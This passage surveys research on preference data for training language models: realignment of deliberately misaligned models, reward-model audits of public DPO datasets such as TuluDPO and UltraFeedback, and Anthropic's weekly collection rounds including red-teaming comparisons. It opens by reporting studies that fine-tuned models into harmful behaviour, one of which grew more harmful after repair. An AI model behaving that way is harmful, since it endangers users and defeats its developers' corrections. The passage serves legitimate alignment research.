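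Two further studies taught models harmful behaviour and then tried to train it out. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models of three sizes to behave harmfully, then fine-tuned them again to reverse the harm. The second round partly or fully worked in almost every case, and the largest model trained on trivia returned almost to its original level. The exception was the smallest model trained on code, which became more harmful after the second round. These experiments used fine-tuning without preference pairs.

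*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports weaker recovery. Most repair methods had only a limited effect on how unsafe the models were. DPO generally worked best for Llama 3.1, except on models made unsafe by training with LoRA or its compressed variant QLoRA. Repair could also make models less useful. In one case, a round of LoRA training reduced Llama's average usefulness score from 77.5 to 55.8.

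Unlearning deliberate harm is a different task from unlearning excessive apologizing, and neither study shows how hard the second would be. Both began the repair from the altered model. A developer who has kept the model from before last year's preference tuning can instead start again from that earlier model, as full retraining did in the comparison with TRACE, and has no habits from that round to remove.

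## Audits of public datasets and developers' training reports

Real datasets, unlike the simulated histories, rarely record when a preference changed. To check how many stored labels still look right, researchers have rescored the pairs with another reward model and counted how often it scored the rejected response above the chosen one.

### Rescoring five public datasets

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Dong and colleagues, to rescore five datasets that developers of open models often use for DPO. In four of the datasets, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher on Code-Preference-Pairs, whose makers created each rejected response by inserting bugs into working code.

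Djuhera and colleagues then trained two models on each dataset, once with all the pairs and once without those that FsfairX ranked the other way. The last two columns show how much dropping the disputed pairs changed the average score on 14 benchmarks, in points.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Mixture of more than seven datasets | +0.98 | +0.92 |
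| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | Mixture of high-scoring pairs | +0.87 | +0.57 |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4's scores | +1.46 | +0.65 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Averaged human ratings | +0.92 | +1.54 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Inserted bugs | +0.46 | +0.71 |

The gains are small, but they appear in all ten comparisons even though the filtered datasets are smaller. As a group, the disputed pairs seem to have hurt training more than they helped. Filtering produced a similar gain on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset. Keeping only the pairs with the widest reward gaps lowered scores there, so the direction of the label mattered more than the size of the gap.

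They also built their own mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets. They kept pairs with well-written prompts and high-scoring chosen responses, removed duplicate prompts and disputed pairs, and then added back examples of tasks that the filters had left underrepresented. UltraMix has about 190,000 pairs, 81% of them from TuluDPO, and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. All eight models tested scored 1.1 to 2.5 points higher with UltraMix than with TuluDPO.

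It is harder to say how much of that came from removing disputed pairs. Without this step, the UltraMix recipe scored about 3 points lower on both Llama and Qwen, and slightly below TuluDPO. When the researchers pooled the five datasets and applied only this step, the result was lower still. Checking the labels therefore helped as part of a broader clean-up but didn't make up for a poor choice of data.

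To check that the result didn't depend on FsfairX, Djuhera and colleagues scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, Skywork. They found that the distribution of reward gaps had a similar overall shape, though Skywork produced more extreme gaps in both directions, and they take this as support for their choice of scorer. However, similar distributions don't show that the two models flagged the same pairs as mislabelled. If each independently flagged a quarter of the pairs, both would flag only about 6% of them. A pair-by-pair comparison would have been more informative.

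### What a reversed label can mean

A new score might contradict an old label for three main reasons. At the airline, last year's labeller may have mistakenly ranked an invented fare rule above a correct one, in which case the label was always wrong. The new scorer may be wrong, for example because it gives higher scores to answers that sound confident. Or the labeller may have correctly followed last year's guidelines by choosing a padded answer that management no longer wants, which is the only one of the three cases where the label is outdated.

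Ordinary mistakes could produce all the disagreement in the audit. Suppose the labels and the scorer are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will then disagree on $2\times0.85\times0.15$, or about 25%, of the pairs, even if nobody's preferences have changed. In half of these cases the label is wrong, and in the other half the scorer is. Swapping every disputed label would therefore spoil as many labels as it corrected. Dropping the disputed pairs would still help, because about 97% of the remaining labels would be right. (Real judges tend to struggle with the same close calls, so the improvement would be smaller.)

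Several details of the audit also point away from ageing:

- FsfairX appeared in May 2024, about six months *before* TuluDPO, yet it agreed with TuluDPO's labels about as often as with those of UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023.
- FsfairX learned partly from UltraFeedback itself and from Anthropic's dialogues of 2022. A newer reward model can carry an older standard.
- Most of the 14 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, where the right answers haven't changed. Better scores after filtering suggest that the disputed labels were poor from the start.
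- For HelpSteer2, the researchers created the preference labels themselves by averaging human ratings. The ratings include complexity and verbosity, so some of the labels may not match any person's overall verdict.

UltraFeedback's labels were noisy to begin with. Djuhera and colleagues point out that direct agreement with people was only 59 to 68%, and that GPT-4 often gave both responses in a pair the same score. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes the dataset as highly consistent with human preference because reward models trained on it predicted human choices better than most competitors.

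Disagreement can be even higher in new data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The check covered about 320 comparisons, which may have been harder than average. Near-ties can't explain much of the disagreement, because the team had already excluded comparisons where the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference. A more likely reason is that Anthropic had largely let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

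An airline could distinguish between the three explanations by having people judge a sample of disputed pairs twice, under last year's guidelines and under this year's. If both verdicts contradict the stored label, the label was probably always wrong. If both support the label, the scorer is probably wrong. If only the verdict under the new guidelines contradicts the label, the label is outdated. The airline needs to have kept the old guidelines, and the sample needs to be large enough that a few careless judgements don't decide the result.

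Developers could also make labels easier to check by storing the reasons for them. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) replaces the AI judge with explicit rules that produce each label from recorded attributes of the prompt and responses. The system saves the steps behind each label. A solver checks that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same attributes, and the researchers list the combinations of attributes that no rule covers. If a developer later changed a rule, rerunning the rules on the stored attributes should show which labels had flipped. Rerunning them would not catch incorrect attributes, and rules about tone would be harder to write than rules about safety.

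### How training treats contradictory labels

A model does not necessarily learn anything from a label that conflicts with the rest of its dataset. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) searched Anthropic's dialogues for labels that contradict those on closely matched examples, and used frontier models as arbitrators to confirm 3,869 of them. It then tracked the implicit rewards of the pairs with these labels while training Qwen3.5-9B with DPO.

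In the confirmed contradictions, the average implied reward fell to −1.22 for the chosen responses and −1.00 for the rejected ones. So on average the model ranked these pairs against their labels, presumably because it generalized from the much larger number of consistent pairs.

Outdated labels are less likely to be overruled in this way. If the airline's labellers followed the old guidelines, thousands of pairs favour long, deferential answers and reinforce one another. This fits the simulated label changes, in which DPO still worked with a large minority of labels reversed but failed when nearly all the old ones were reversed. An audit that counts disputed labels without checking whether they all favour the same kind of answer could therefore miss their most important feature.

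### Relabelling compared with filtering

Djuhera and colleagues dropped the disputed pairs instead of swapping their labels. To test relabelling directly, researchers could train one model on UltraFeedback's original labels and another on new labels for the same responses, then compare the two models' outputs. Researchers have often relabelled the dataset, but usually as a control. Sun and colleagues, for example, relabelled it only to match their fresh pairs, so their results don't show what effect the new labels had. They also replaced GPT-4's labels with those of the much smaller PairRM, so the new labels may not be better.

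In an earlier experiment, Ivison and colleagues divided UltraFeedback's responses into those from the highest-scoring, middle-scoring and lowest-scoring models. Within each group, they paired the best response to a prompt with a random lower-scoring one. They concluded that GPT-4's choices between responses mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote them. If so, relabelling old responses could be worthwhile. But Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response had a large effect, so relabelling would probably work best where the stored pairs already include a good answer.

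Pan and colleagues also defend using reward-model scores to measure quality, partly because data selected this way trained better models. That is a sensible reason to filter data with a reward model, but it doesn't show that the model scores any particular pair correctly, or that its scores match the preferences of an airline that has just changed its policy on apologies.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) takes only the prompts from the old dataset and collects new preference data for them. But after each batch, it updates its reward estimates using both the new data and the samples collected earlier.

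### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues described in unusual detail how Anthropic collected preferences in rounds. Crowdworkers chatted with the company's models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. They chose the more helpful response in the helpfulness task and the more *harmful* one in the "red-teaming" task, where they tried to provoke harmful behaviour.

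The data came in three batches. The last column shows how often the final preference model, trained on all three, agreed with the crowdworkers on helpfulness comparisons left out of its training.

| Batch | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several samples, usually 16, according to an early preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
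| Online | A series of models trained with RLHF, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None | 67% |

In each online round, the team trained the best policy it could and used that policy to collect new comparisons. It then trained new preference models on all the comparisons collected so far, and trained new policies against those models instead of continuing to train the previous round's policy. To keep the responses varied, it gave crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

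Agreement was lowest on the newest data because, according to Bai and colleagues, good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. This is another reason not to treat disagreement as a measure of the data's age.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models trained with online data, but those models had also trained on about 20% more data with better settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison using only helpfulness data. They trained one policy against a preference model trained on the 44,000 base comparisons, and another against a preference model trained on an equal-sized mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons from each batch. With training settings otherwise the same, crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

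This is good evidence that replacing two thirds of the old data was worthwhile. It doesn't show why, because the newer batches had better responses, new human labels and different prompts. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues think the group's quality probably improved. The experiment also doesn't show that the old data were harmful, since a third of the winning mixture came from the first batch. A run without any data from that batch would have tested this.

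### When the old data lacked the desired behaviour

The same report describes how the developer's goals for its data changed. The red-teaming comparisons taught models to avoid harmful responses, and a simple refusal was enough to score well. Bai and colleagues later wanted models to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation".

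The stored comparisons contained little guidance on how to do this. Crowdworkers had continued the conversation with the more harmful response at each turn, so after the first turn the data lacked the examples the models needed of sophisticated replies to harmful requests. Swapping labels wouldn't have helped, because the comparisons already treated the less harmful response as better.

As a partial fix, the team used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. It also planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response instead of the worst.

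Anthropic's dialogues have remained in use since then. FsfairX was trained on them, and the 2026 audit of contradictory labels used them for DPO. Anyone who reuses the red-teaming half is using data collected with a method that the dataset's creators decided in 2022 to change.

### What other developers have disclosed

Published accounts of other developers' practices are less complete. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) and Dong and colleagues cover two other early projects. Djuhera and colleagues describe the preference data behind Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2).

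| Developer and project | Date | Source of responses | Labeller | Treatment of older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Reddit summaries | 2020 | The updated policy, in rounds | People | Retrained the reward model on new feedback |
| Anthropic, assistant | 2022 | Successive versions of its own models | Crowdworkers | Kept it and mixed in each new round |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | The updated policy, in rounds | People | Data and training details not fully open, according to Dong and colleagues |
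| Ai2, Tülu 3 | 2024 | The model in training and many others | Not recorded for each pair | Merged older public datasets into one mixture |

The first three developers paid people to label new responses in repeated rounds, which suggests they thought it was worth the cost. *RLHF Deciphered* calls the procedure effective but expensive and slow. None of these accounts describes a developer relabelling or discarding a batch because its own preferences had changed, though developers may have done so without publishing it. Djuhera and colleagues note that most frontier developers don't disclose their preference pairs, so outsiders can't see which pairs they have retired.

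Newer recipes are also harder to classify as reuse or fresh collection. Zhao and colleagues report that recent systems increasingly combine offline data with online reinforcement learning, and some also replay earlier responses. In recipes like Olmo 3's, each response's label depends on which model wrote it, so there may be no earlier judgement to revise if the developer's preferences change.

TuluDPO, the preference mixture for Tülu 3, shares many prompts with UltraFeedback but has different responses to them, which suggests that its creators kept the prompts and generated new responses. Djuhera and colleagues describe the differences as generally minor and mostly stylistic. They also say that TuluDPO inherits pairs from several earlier mixtures without metadata for each sample. So a developer who wanted to give its older pairs less weight would first have to work out who labelled each pair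 and when.
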